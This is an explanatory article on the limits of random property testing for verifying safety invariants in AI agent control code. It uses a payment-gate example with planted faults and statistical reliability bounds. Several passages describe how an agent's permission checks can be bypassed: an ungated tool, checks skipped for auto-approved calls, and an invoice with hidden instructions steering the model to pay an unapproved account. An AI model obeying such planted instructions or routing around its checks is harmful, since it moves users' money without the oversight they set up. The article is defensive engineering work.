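# Limits of randomized property testing for verifying agent safety guarantees

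## Safety invariants in agent control code and how random property tests check them

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out actions for it, such as running commands, editing files or paying invoices. The model only produces text. The software reads the text, decides whether to allow the action it requests, and performs the action if allowed. People who deploy agents usually want a few rules, such as a spending limit, to hold whatever the model writes. Randomized property testing is a popular way to check such a rule. A program generates thousands of random inputs, runs the software on each, and looks for a case where the rule breaks. One such case shows that the software is faulty. If a run finds none, it is much harder to judge how strongly the result supports the rule, because that depends on how the program drew its inputs and exactly what the test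 checked.

### How an agent acts

Engineers tend to call the software around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Harnesses range from about 100 lines of Python in a research baseline to around a million lines in a commercial product. A plainer name for the harness is control code, because it parses the model's output, checks permissions and runs tools. A tool is any function that the control code can execute at the model's request, such as a shell command or a bank transfer.

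Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the resulting loop for developers who build on its agent software. The control code sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model returns text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments, for instance `pay` with an account number and an amount. The control code parses the request and passes it to the policy checker, which allows or denies each proposed call. If the checker allows the call, the tool runs, and the control code adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a response without a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and notes that a single user message can lead to hundreds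 of tool calls.

When a policy checker denies a call, it must prevent the call from taking effect and inform the model. In the set-up of *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a rejected call never reaches the function that would have executed it, so the stored state does not change. In Anthropic's software, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. A policy checker therefore has to handle sequences of related attempts, some of them variations on a call it has just refused.

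Real checkers are more complex than a single if-statement. In the one Anthropic ships, a call can pass through six steps: custom functions the developer has attached (hooks), rules that deny, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow, and a callback function in the developer's program. Any step can decide the call or pass it on, so a check in the last step does not apply to a call that an earlier step has approved.

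### Questions about the code and questions about the model

An agent can pay the wrong person because the model proposed a payment it shouldn't have, for example after someone hid instructions in an invoice, or because the control code allowed a payment that the rules forbid. The model is a neural network that can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so studying its proposals requires statistics. The control code is a mostly deterministic program, which means it reaches the same verdict whenever it is given the same stored state and the same tool call.

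*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the separation between reasoning and enforcement in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two occupy separate code paths, and the model never accesses the file system or the network directly. The paper argues that a manipulated model therefore cannot override the permission checks. This is right if the checks do what their developers intended. The paper also cites a rough community estimate that only about 1.6% of the codebase is AI decision logic, which gives an idea of how much conventional software could contain mistakes.

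A tester can check the control code alone by replacing the model with a script that issues the tool calls. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) uses such "scripted" runs to show whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would do. The researchers took two precautions that apply to any test of this kind. They judged each result by the actual state of the agent's container, not by what the tool reported, and they counted a block only after confirming that the script had attempted the action. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, also uses scripted stand-ins for the model, in a catalogue where 56 of 83 invariant clauses are tagged "Tested".

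Control code is only mostly deterministic, partly because some policy checkers now contain a model. Barbaste and colleagues found one in Codex, where a separate reviewing session reassesses an action that would otherwise need the user's approval, and in OpenHands the agent can rate the risk of its own actions. Random tests of the code can't establish whether such a reviewer judges well, but they can check the code around it. For example, Codex is supposed to refuse the action if the reviewer times out or returns malformed output, and random tests can check that rule. Timing is the other source of variation. Anthropic's software can run several read-only tools at the same time, and real networks fail unpredictably. A tester who wants repeatable results has to replace the clock and the network with simulated ones.

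### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the ordered record of events in one run. For an agent, these events include proposed calls, decisions, results, human approvals and failures. A safety invariant is a rule that must hold at every step of every trace.

A small payment gate will serve as the worked example. It is a policy checker in front of a tool called `pay`, which asks a bank to transfer a whole number of dollars to an account with a 32-bit number. A person can approve a payment to a particular account for a particular amount, and can send a stop signal. The gate has to keep three invariants:

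- **Spending.** The transfers made so far never add up to more than $10,000.
- **Approval.** Every transfer of $1,000 or more has its own earlier approval for that account and amount, and no two transfers share one.
- **Stop.** After a stop signal, no tool starts and no transfer begins.

A program can check each of these conditions on a trace. The approval rule, for example, requires that at every point in the trace, for each account and each amount of $1,000 or more, there have been no more transfers than approvals.

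In the informal phrase of Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, a safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the exact version. Take a property to be a set *L* of infinite traces, the acceptable ones. *L* is a safety property if every trace outside *L* has a bad prefix: a finite opening stretch such that no continuation whatever, however well behaved, lies in *L*. Once $10,001 has left the account, nothing that happens later can make the trace acceptable. (Agent runs do end, of course. Lamport, in *Liveness*, deals with this by treating a finite run as one in which the final state repeats forever.)

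A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as every approved payment going through. No finite observation can refute it, because the payment could still go through later. Alpern and Schneider showed how to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that together are equivalent to the original, at least for properties that a certain kind of automaton can specify. "The payment goes through eventually" is a liveness property, but "the payment goes through within thirty seconds" is a safety property, because a thirty-second trace is enough to show a failure. Lamport makes the same point with a deadline of a billion years.

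Random testing suits safety properties because every test run is finite, and a finite run can show a violation conclusively. But a system can satisfy a safety property without doing anything useful. Lamport's example is a resource-sharing scheme that never lets two processes use the resource at once because it never lets any process use it. Similarly, a payment gate that denies every payment satisfies all three invariants.

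Not every limit in real software is an invariant in this strict sense. Anthropic's agent software has a spending cap for model usage, but it checks spending against the cap only after a response has arrived, because the cost of a response depends on its length. Spending can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents working in parallel) spend before they stop. Anthropic discloses this and advises leaving headroom. The payment gate can enforce its limit strictly because it has the amount before the money moves.

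### Property-based testing, step by step

Developers usually test a program by example, writing down one input and the output it should give. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out a weakness of this method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. A developer who did not think of an edge case when testing probably did not think of it when writing the code either. In property-based testing, the developer instead writes a general statement about how the program should behave, and a tool generates the examples to check it. Claessen and Hughes introduced such a tool for the programming language Haskell in *QuickCheck*, and most later tools keep its basic design.

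A random property test needs a property, which is a function that expresses the invariant in executable form. It takes an input, runs the code and returns true or false. The test also needs a generator, a program that turns random numbers into test inputs and determines which inputs are possible and how likely each one is. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (Keles, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest as two loops. The first repeatedly generates an input and evaluates the property until the property fails or the test reaches its maximum number of attempts. If the property fails, the second loop, called shrinking, tries smaller versions of the failing input, keeping any that still fail, until it can make no further reduction.

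Even a very simple property can expose a bug. Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent write property tests for popular Python packages. One test checked only that samples from the Wald distribution, which covers positive numbers, were positive. NumPy, the standard numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples because of a numerically unstable calculation, and the maintainers merged a fix.

Testing an agent's control code with a single input is rarely enough, because the interesting failures depend on what happened before. Stateful tests therefore generate sequences of operations. *Stateful tests*, a guide for users of the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes the aim as generating "not just data but entire tests". The user lists some primitive actions, and the library looks for an order and values that lead to a failure. For the payment gate, such a test might run as follows.

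```
repeat 10,000 times:
    start a new gate, a simulated bank and an empty trace
    steps = random list of up to 30 operations, each one of
        approve(account, amount)
        pay(account, amount)     # sometimes repeats an approved pair
        stop()
    for each step in steps:
        run the step and add its events to the trace
        if the trace breaks an invariant:
            return shrink(steps)
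report "no violation found"
```

The test includes no model. The generator proposes payments in the model's place, and it also simulates the bank and the person who approves payments. The simulated bank randomly completes a transfer, refuses it or times out, and a timeout can come before or after the money has moved. Lamport justifies this freedom by noting that a timeout can almost always be modeled as an event that may happen at any moment, since its exact timing generally affects performance and not correctness. Hegel, a Rust library built on Hypothesis, checks the invariants after each *successful* action. It is therefore safer to make a timeout a normal outcome of `pay` than an error that aborts the step, because the check may not run after an aborted step.

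Suppose a faulty version of the gate checks whether past spending exceeds $10,000 but omits the new payment. A random sequence of 26 operations might expose this bug, though most of the operations would be irrelevant. The shrinking loop deletes operations and lowers numbers as long as the violation persists, and could reduce the sequence to two steps that nearly identify the bug: approve $10,001 to account 0, then pay it. But the loop finds only a local minimum. If the original failure consisted entirely of payments below $1,000, the loop can't shrink it to fewer than eleven payments, because ten would total at most $9,990. It can't get from those eleven payments to the two-step version by deleting operations or lowering numbers.

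Shrinking can also make an input invalid, for example by deleting an approval that a later payment refers to. Keles and colleagues describe a remedy called integrated shrinking, in which the framework reduces the random numbers that went into the generator instead of the sequence that came out, so the shrunken input still satisfies the constraints the developer built into the generator. Writing the shrinking function by hand, the older method, is more work but often produces substantially smaller examples.

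### Fuzzing, adversarial search, exhaustive checking and proof

Several other techniques look for violations of the same invariants, or try to rule them out.

**Fuzzing** also runs a program on large numbers of random inputs, but traditionally watches only for crashes, hangs and similar symptoms. It can therefore miss a gate that pays an invoice twice without crashing. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) says that fuzzing has a weaker oracle, the check that decides whether a run was correct, than property-based testing. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutates them to make more.

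**Adversarial search** chooses inputs to cause a violation, whether or not they resemble typical use. The "targeted" testing that Keles and colleagues describe is similar because it uses a scoring function to steer the generator towards inputs that come closer to a goal. For the payment gate, the score might be the total spent.

**Bounded exhaustive checking** tries every input or event sequence up to a stated size instead of sampling them at random. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses a simplified model of an agent's rules for actions, budgets and obligations. The model has only 273 reachable states, so a program can check five invariants in every one.

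A **formal proof** is a mathematical argument, normally checked by a computer, that the property holds for all inputs and for sequences of any length. It depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it.

### Three faults in the payment gate

Comparing these methods calls for known faults to look for. Here is the gate again as code, with three of them planted.

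```
pay(account, amount):
    if stopped: deny
    if spent + amount > 10000: deny
    if amount >= 1000 and account != 3141592653:     # F1
        approval = an unused approval for (account, amount)
        if there is none: deny
    spent = spent + amount
    reply = bank.transfer(account, amount)
    if reply is "refused": spent = spent - amount
    if reply is "done": mark the approval, if any, as used   # F2
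    return reply

schedule_payment(account, amount, date):             # F3
    bank.transfer_on(date, account, amount)
```

**F1 is a hard-coded exception** that lets payments to account 3141592653 skip the approval check. A developer might add this for a test account and forget to remove it. The spending limit and the stop signal still apply to that account, and the gate treats every other account correctly. The fault affects one of the 4,294,967,296 possible 32-bit numbers.

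**F2 is an approval that remains valid after a timeout.** The gate marks an approval as used only when the bank confirms the transfer. If the bank moves the money but the confirmation is lost, the approval can be used again. The model receives a timeout error and reasonably retries, and the gate allows the second transfer under the same approval. Three operations reproduce the fault: approve $1,000 to account 0, pay it with a timeout after the transfer, and pay it again. The fault breaks only the approval invariant, because the gate adds the amount to the spending total before it contacts the bank, so the total stays accurate. Marking the approval as used before the transfer would fix the fault but reduce liveness, because if the bank timed out without moving any money, a legitimate payment would be stuck until someone approved it again.

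**F3 bypasses the gate.** A second tool, `schedule_payment`, instructs the bank to make a transfer on a later date without going through the gate. The transfer needs no approval, does not count towards the limit, and goes ahead even if somebody has sent the stop signal in the meantime. All three invariants can therefore fail without any fault in the gate's logic.

F3 violates complete mediation, an old principle of computer security. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents by requiring the system to check every attempted access at the point of use. Real agent software leaves room for much the same mistake, although F3 may look like the least realistic of the three faults because one would expect somebody to notice a whole unguarded tool. Anthropic warns developers that calls to automatically approved tools never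 reach the final callback, so permission checks placed there are silently bypassed. It recommends putting such checks in a hook at the first step, which runs for those calls too. In OpenAI's Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox that confines shell commands covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

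## What a run of passing random tests says about failure probability

If the random test of the payment gate runs all 10,000 sequences without finding a violation, the result puts an upper limit on the gate's failure probability, the chance that one input drawn from a stated distribution violates the property. In this test, an input is a whole sequence of up to 30 operations, and the generator determines the distribution. The gate may still contain F1, the exception for a single account number, because random draws will almost never hit that number.

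### The 3/n bound

Call the failure probability *p* and assume that the tests are independent. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) start from the same equation with an adjustable confidence level in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

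| Tests passed | 95% upper bound on p | Expected violations in 100 million inputs if p is at the bound | Computing time at 1 millisecond per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 | 17 minutes |
| 3,000,000,000 | one in a billion | 0.1 | 35 days |

If each input is a single tool call, 10,000 passes are compatible with 30,000 violations in 100 million calls. A popular agent could make that many calls in a million conversations, since one user message can lead to hundreds of them. The true number of violations could also be zero, because 0.03% is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. But a safety invariant forbids even one violation, and if p were 0.03%, the next 10,000 inputs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

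Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the "95%" means software with a failure probability worse than the bound would pass all the tests no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular gate has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, because that also depends on how likely the gate was to be good before testing.

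The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that a software test gives information only about the sequence it actually ran, because software does not behave continuously. By contrast, a bridge's behaviour changes smoothly between loads, so an engineer can test it at a few critical ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that modern statistical tools do not assume continuity. This seems right for the 3/n bound. Like an opinion poll, which works even if neighbours vote differently, the bound needs only a random sample. But Rushby's point still holds for individual inputs, because the bound limits the total probability of all failing inputs together and gives no information about any particular input that the test did not run.

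### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis treats p as uncertain. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents someone's beliefs about p before testing, and updates it with the test results. The simplest prior makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n passes, the probability that p is at most b is then 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, which again puts the 95% bound at about 3/n. Under the same prior, the probability that the next m tests all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 passes, the next test has a 1 in 10,002 chance of failing, but another 10,000 tests have only about an even chance of all passing.

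The two approaches agree here because of the flat prior, which is a strange belief for a developer to hold because it implies a 99% chance that the gate fails on more than one input in a hundred. Other priors give different answers from the same tests. Salako and Zhao compare three priors that have the same average value of p, 1 in 10,000, but different shapes. After 10,000 passes, the chance that the next test fails is about 1 in 15,000 under one prior, 1 in 20,000 under another and 1 in 110,000 under the most optimistic. This sevenfold spread comes entirely from details of the priors' shapes that most people would struggle to justify.

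### Why testing alone cannot support ultra-high reliability

Aircraft regulators have long wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such a requirement. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure when running a single copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

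*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure to give the software even odds of surviving a billion more. A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion then comes almost entirely from the prior. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who gives the software even odds of surviving a million hours after seeing 1,000 without failure must have given it a 46% chance of doing so before the test began.

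Two apparent ways around the limits of random testing don't help much. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns from this in data from a command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure at that point, and by the 130th, for 70 times the estimate at that point. Frequent bugs show up early, and the rare ones that remain take a long time to find. The second is to have separate teams write several versions and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two teams that wrote payment gates from the same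 specification might well both forget about lost confirmations.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrink to 16 days. They set the exception aside because it doesn't apply to real-time systems such as flight controls. The exception does cover the policy checker in an agent's control code, which spends most of its time waiting for the model, and a simulated bank replies at once. At a millisecond per test, three billion tests would take 35 days on one processor core, or less than nine hours on a hundred.

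So for control code, trusting the test is a bigger obstacle than running enough tests. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, and they deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test program and its oracle can be fully trusted. Three billion passes support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion only if the chance of a serious mistake in the test itself is even smaller, which is hard to believe of most test code.

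### Combining tests with other evidence

Other evidence, such as code review, formal proof or the developers' record, can supply some of the missing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) expected only a modest gain from it. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all ten projects that have used it. Starting from a flat prior, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh system is not reliable enough.

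Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Testers later ran 5,000 simulated demands on the software, and 5,000 passes support one in 1,000 with 99.3% confidence. The owner of the payment gate could similarly reduce the reliability required of the gate by having the bank enforce its own limit on the account.

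Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior evidence without requiring a complete prior. An assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that p is below one in 100,000 and has no view about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, all of that 1% falls on p = 1, so the reviewer must allow about a 1% chance that the next input fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until the system has operated extensively without failures.

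The method supports more confidence when the assessor has reason to believe that the software contains no relevant faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) developed this case for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. If the prior probability of no faults is 90%, a period of operation without mishaps supports at least 94% confidence that the next period, five times as long, will also be free of them. For the gate, 10,000 passes would then give at least a 94% chance that the next 50,000 sequences pass, compared with 17% under the flat prior.

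Most of that 94% was there before testing, since a gate with a 90% chance of being faultless has at least a 90% chance of passing any number of tests. The argument therefore depends on where the 90% came from. With a prior of 50%, the same 10,000 passes would support 95% confidence over only the next 2,000 sequences. A single failure would rule out a faultless gate, and the prior would then guarantee no level of confidence that future sequences will pass.

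Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how many more tests are needed when the prior is only partly specified. With the flat prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. The requirement rises to 46,861 when they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to p being below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. They acknowledge that for ultra-high reliability the assessor's prior beliefs will strongly influence the answer. Conservative inference makes clear how much of the conclusion comes from the tests and how much from the prior, but it does not overcome the objection from 1993.

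### What the bound assumes

The calculation is valid only if the draws are independent, the property detects every violation, the code does not change, and the generator matches the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the code meets in real use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists similar conditions for statistical testing.

Independence is fairly easy to arrange for the payment gate because every test starts a new gate with an empty trace. It is easily lost, though, if a nightly job always uses the same random seed, because the job then runs the same 10,000 sequences every night. After a year the bound is still 0.03%, although the log contains 3.65 million passes.

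Salako and Zhao examine what happens when an assessor is unsure whether test results are independent. In the extreme case, the results are so strongly correlated that a run that starts with a pass never fails. Software with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. They also consider an assessor who assigns only a 5% probability to positive correlation. As passes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run of passes is also what one would see if the tests were too easy or the oracle did not work. After a few million passes, planting a known fault and checking whether the test catches it is probably more useful than running a few million more tests.

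**An incomplete property** weakens the bound. If the misses are random and a test detects only a fraction d of the violations that occur, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a property that misses half of them raises a bound of 0.03% to 0.06%. But misses are usually not random. A property that doesn't check approvals will miss every approval violation, so no number of passing tests can bound how often those occur. As Böhme points out, a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the test can detect.

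**Changed code** needs new tests. A fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. The nuclear industry usually corrects the software and restarts the test count from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule, in which the assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix achieved nothing. With the flat prior, one failure raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229.

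### When real use differs from the generator

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for an agent. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound on failure probability for cases where it does not hold. They divide the inputs into classes and, for each class, divide its share of real use by the number of tests it received. The bound is roughly 3 times the largest of these ratios, so one common but barely tested class can determine the result.

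In one example, 3,000 random tests all pass. They are divided among five classes of input in proportion to expected use, so the rarest class, at 0.2% of use, gets six tests. As long as those proportions hold, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4%, even though the code and test results are the same. Six passes show only, with 95% confidence, that inputs in this class fail less than about 39% of the time, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

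For the payment gate, the rare class might be sequences in which the bank moves the money but its confirmation gets lost. These sequences are unusual in a normal week but common during a network outage, and they are where F2 lets the model use one approval twice. Testers can lower the bound by testing rare classes more than their expected share would justify. In the example, 300 extra tests of the rare class reduce the bound from 4% to about 0.22%, and 300 extra tests of every class restore the original 0.1%. The extra tests take little time to run on control code, but they cover only classes that the tester has thought of. The gate's generator never calls `schedule_payment`, so that class goes untested. If 2% of real operations go through that tool, the tests cannot rule out a violation rate of at least 2%, however many sequences pass.

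In F1, a generator that draws account numbers uniformly picks the exempt account about once in 4.3 billion payments, but a company that pays a supplier through that account might use it for one payment in a hundred. The 0.03% bound would still be correct for the generator's inputs, but 1% of the company's payments would skip the approval check.

An agent's operational profile is also less stable than a reactor's. Developers can replace the model without touching the control code, and the same program may then receive a very different stream of calls than it did in testing. Testing with traffic recorded from the old model would not settle how often the program fails under the new one. A generator that draws each payment separately will also seldom reproduce the model's retries after a rejection.

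The average failure probability over random inputs is irrelevant when an opponent chooses the input. Someone who controls the exempt account can hide instructions to pay it in an invoice. If the model follows them, every such payment of $1,000 or more goes through without the approval it needs, up to the spending limit. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, the opponent has given one class a 100% share of use, and can choose a class that received no tests.

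People use random testing as evidence that systems are secure against attackers. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify that medical devices are safe from remote attack. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme would like certifiers to set a measurable limit on residual risk, the chance that the next test reveals a bug when none has been found so far. Böhme suggests estimating this risk from the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once during testing. This would be better than relying on experience alone, but the estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's next input. An attacker who can read the code or search it for weaknesses has a much better chance of finding one.

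## Inputs and event sequences that random generators rarely produce

A random test finds a fault only if its generator produces an input that triggers the fault. If each draw triggers it with probability q, a tester needs about 3/q draws for a 95% chance of finding it, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. At a millisecond per test, a fault that affects one input in a thousand takes about three seconds to find, and a fault that affects a single 32-bit number takes about five months. Testers don't know q for a fault they haven't found, but some kinds of input are rare for predictable reasons, and a developer who knows those reasons can often change the generator to produce more of them.

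### Exact values and narrow boundaries

A generator that draws account numbers uniformly picks F1's exempt account with probability 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion. The gate's random test makes at most 300,000 payments across its 10,000 sequences, so the chance that it ever pays that account is below 1 in 14,000. Even three billion single-payment tests would together have only about a 50% chance of paying it at least once.

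This case is easy to fix because the account number appears in the gate's source code. A generator that takes one account in ten from a short list of constants in the source would probably produce that number within a hundred payments. This wouldn't help if the gate looked up its exempt accounts in a database. Coverage-guided fuzzers can also raise the odds of producing the number by using feedback from the running program.

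Boundary values cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer writes `amount > 1000` in the approval check instead of `amount >= 1000`. Only a payment of exactly $1,000 exposes the mistake, and a generator that draws whole-dollar amounts uniformly from $1 to $10,000 produces that payment once in 10,000 draws on average. Libraries such as Hypothesis try the boundary values of a data type, such as zero, more often than uniform draws would, but the developer has to specify that 1,000 matters to this check.

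### Fields that must agree, and inputs that must be valid

A payment of $1,000 or more needs an approval for the same account and amount. If the generator drew payments and approvals independently, a given payment would match a given approval about once in 43 trillion tries. The gate would correctly deny almost every large payment, and the test would pass while rarely running the approval-handling code that contains F2. This is why `pay` in the gate's test sometimes reuses an approved pair of account and amount.

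In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of generator matters. They planted bugs in several small programs and ran different generators against each one. A generator "solved" a bug if it found the bug within 60 seconds in all ten trials.

One of their programs stores keys in a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps smaller keys to the left and larger keys to the right. In one planted bug, the delete function removes a key only if it is at the top of the tree. The property deletes two keys in both orders and compares the results, so it fails only if one key is at the top and the other moves to the top once the first has gone. This is less likely in larger trees. For this bug and some others, the number of inputs needed to find the bug rose as trees grew from three to thirty nodes, although testers often assume that large inputs are better because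 they exercise more behaviour at once. Keles and colleagues recommend properties with fewer inputs where possible, and otherwise a generator that takes account of how the inputs depend on each other.

Preconditions cause a related problem because random inputs often fail to satisfy them. For example, the property "inserting a key into a valid tree gives a valid tree" applies only when the original tree is valid. The simplest approach, generating arbitrary trees and discarding the invalid ones, can waste nearly all the work. For one tool in the comparison, 1% of the first thousand trees were valid. For another, which generated smaller trees, the figure was 13%. Stricter preconditions are even harder to satisfy at random. One of the programs was a security monitor that should keep secret data from affecting public results. Testing it requires two machine states that look identical to a public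 observer, and generators based only on the data types almost never produced such a pair.

Discarded inputs also distort the 3/n bound. If 99% of 10,000 inputs fail the precondition, only 100 test the property, and the upper bound on failure probability among valid inputs is 3%, not 0.03%. Most property-testing frameworks report how many inputs they discarded, but Keles and colleagues note that Rust's QuickCheck and Racket's RackCheck do not, so their users could easily overlook how few inputs tested the property.

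The usual remedy is to write a generator that produces only valid inputs, for example by starting with an empty tree and inserting random keys. In the Haskell experiments, hand-written generators of this kind found every planted bug, while a generator that QuickCheck users can derive automatically from the data types failed on 43. On 14 bugs the automatic generator succeeded in some trials and failed in others, so a developer who ran it only once might have missed them.

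Writing these generators can be hard, and some, such as those that produce random well-typed programs, were themselves research results. A tool for the proof language Rocq can instead derive a generator from a formal definition of valid data. On red-black trees, which have a stricter definition of validity than ordinary search trees, the derived generator failed to solve 10 bugs, a generator based on types alone failed to solve 23, and the hand-written one solved them all.

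A generator for testing a policy checker needs to produce invalid inputs as well as valid ones, because the checker's main job is to refuse invalid inputs. F1 is visible only when a payment has no approval. If the generator approved every large payment before making it, test payments to the exempt account would never reveal F1.

### Generators that exclude the failing inputs

In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents design generators. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs almost never trigger, and asked the agents to write Hypothesis tests using the libraries' documentation. The prompt set a budget of 200 random inputs per test, which is few enough that a test has about a 13% chance of missing a bug that affects 1% of its inputs.

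The researchers sorted the bugs into three levels by what a generator must do to reach them. The easiest need at most one constraint on the input, such as a particular range of values. Harder ones need several constraints at once, and the hardest mostly need a sequence of calls. On average, eight models found 66% of the easiest bugs, 60% of the harder ones and 51% of the hardest. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% overall. The stronger models released since would probably do better, but the reasons for the misses also apply to human developers.

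Two mistakes each accounted for 31% of the failures that Jing and colleagues sampled from these runs. One was discarding the inputs that trigger the bug. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards any input that fails a condition, and testers use it to skip cases that seem invalid or uninteresting. In one test, an agent required two values to differ, although the bug appeared only when they were equal. The other mistake was choosing a poor range of inputs. One agent drew cache expiry times from all integers, which made the critical seconds around the expiry time "astronomically unlikely". Another excluded control characters from its random text and so could not reach a bug in how the library handled them.

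No combination of model and prompt in the main experiment reliably found either of two bugs. One requires a rare kind of document, with a table split into at least three interleaved sections. About 70% of inputs trigger the other once a test passes one two-way dictionary to another's `update` function, but the agents rarely made that call. Similarly, scheduling a single large payment without approval would expose F3, but the gate's generator never calls `schedule_payment`.

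### Faults that need several events in order

The gate's test treats the bank's response as part of the `pay` operation, so three operations are enough to reproduce F2. A more detailed test would give the person, the network and the bank their own events. F2 might then take five events in order: the agent requests an approval, a person grants it, the agent pays, the network loses the bank's confirmation, and the agent pays again. If the generator chose each event from twelve equally likely kinds, a random sequence of five events would match this one with probability 1/12⁵, or one in 248,832.

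Longer sequences do much better if the five events only have to occur in order, with any other events allowed in between. At every point, one kind of event would make progress, and it comes next with probability 1/12. The chance that fifty events include all five steps in order is therefore the chance of at least five successes in fifty trials, which is about 0.4.

In real software, unrelated events often do harm. The table shows how the chance changes under less favourable assumptions.

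| Sequence | Chance that one sequence triggers F2 | Chance that 10,000 sequences include one that does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 events | 0.0004% | 4% |
| 50 events, unrelated events do no harm | 40% | Almost 100% |
| 50 events, one of the twelve kinds is a stop signal | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 50 events, any unrelated event resets progress | 0.02% | 84% |
| 50 events with a stop signal, and both payments must match an approval drawn from 10 accounts and 10 amounts | At most 0.004% | At most 33% |
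| 50 events, and both payments must match an account drawn from all 32-bit numbers | Below 10⁻¹⁸ | Practically zero |

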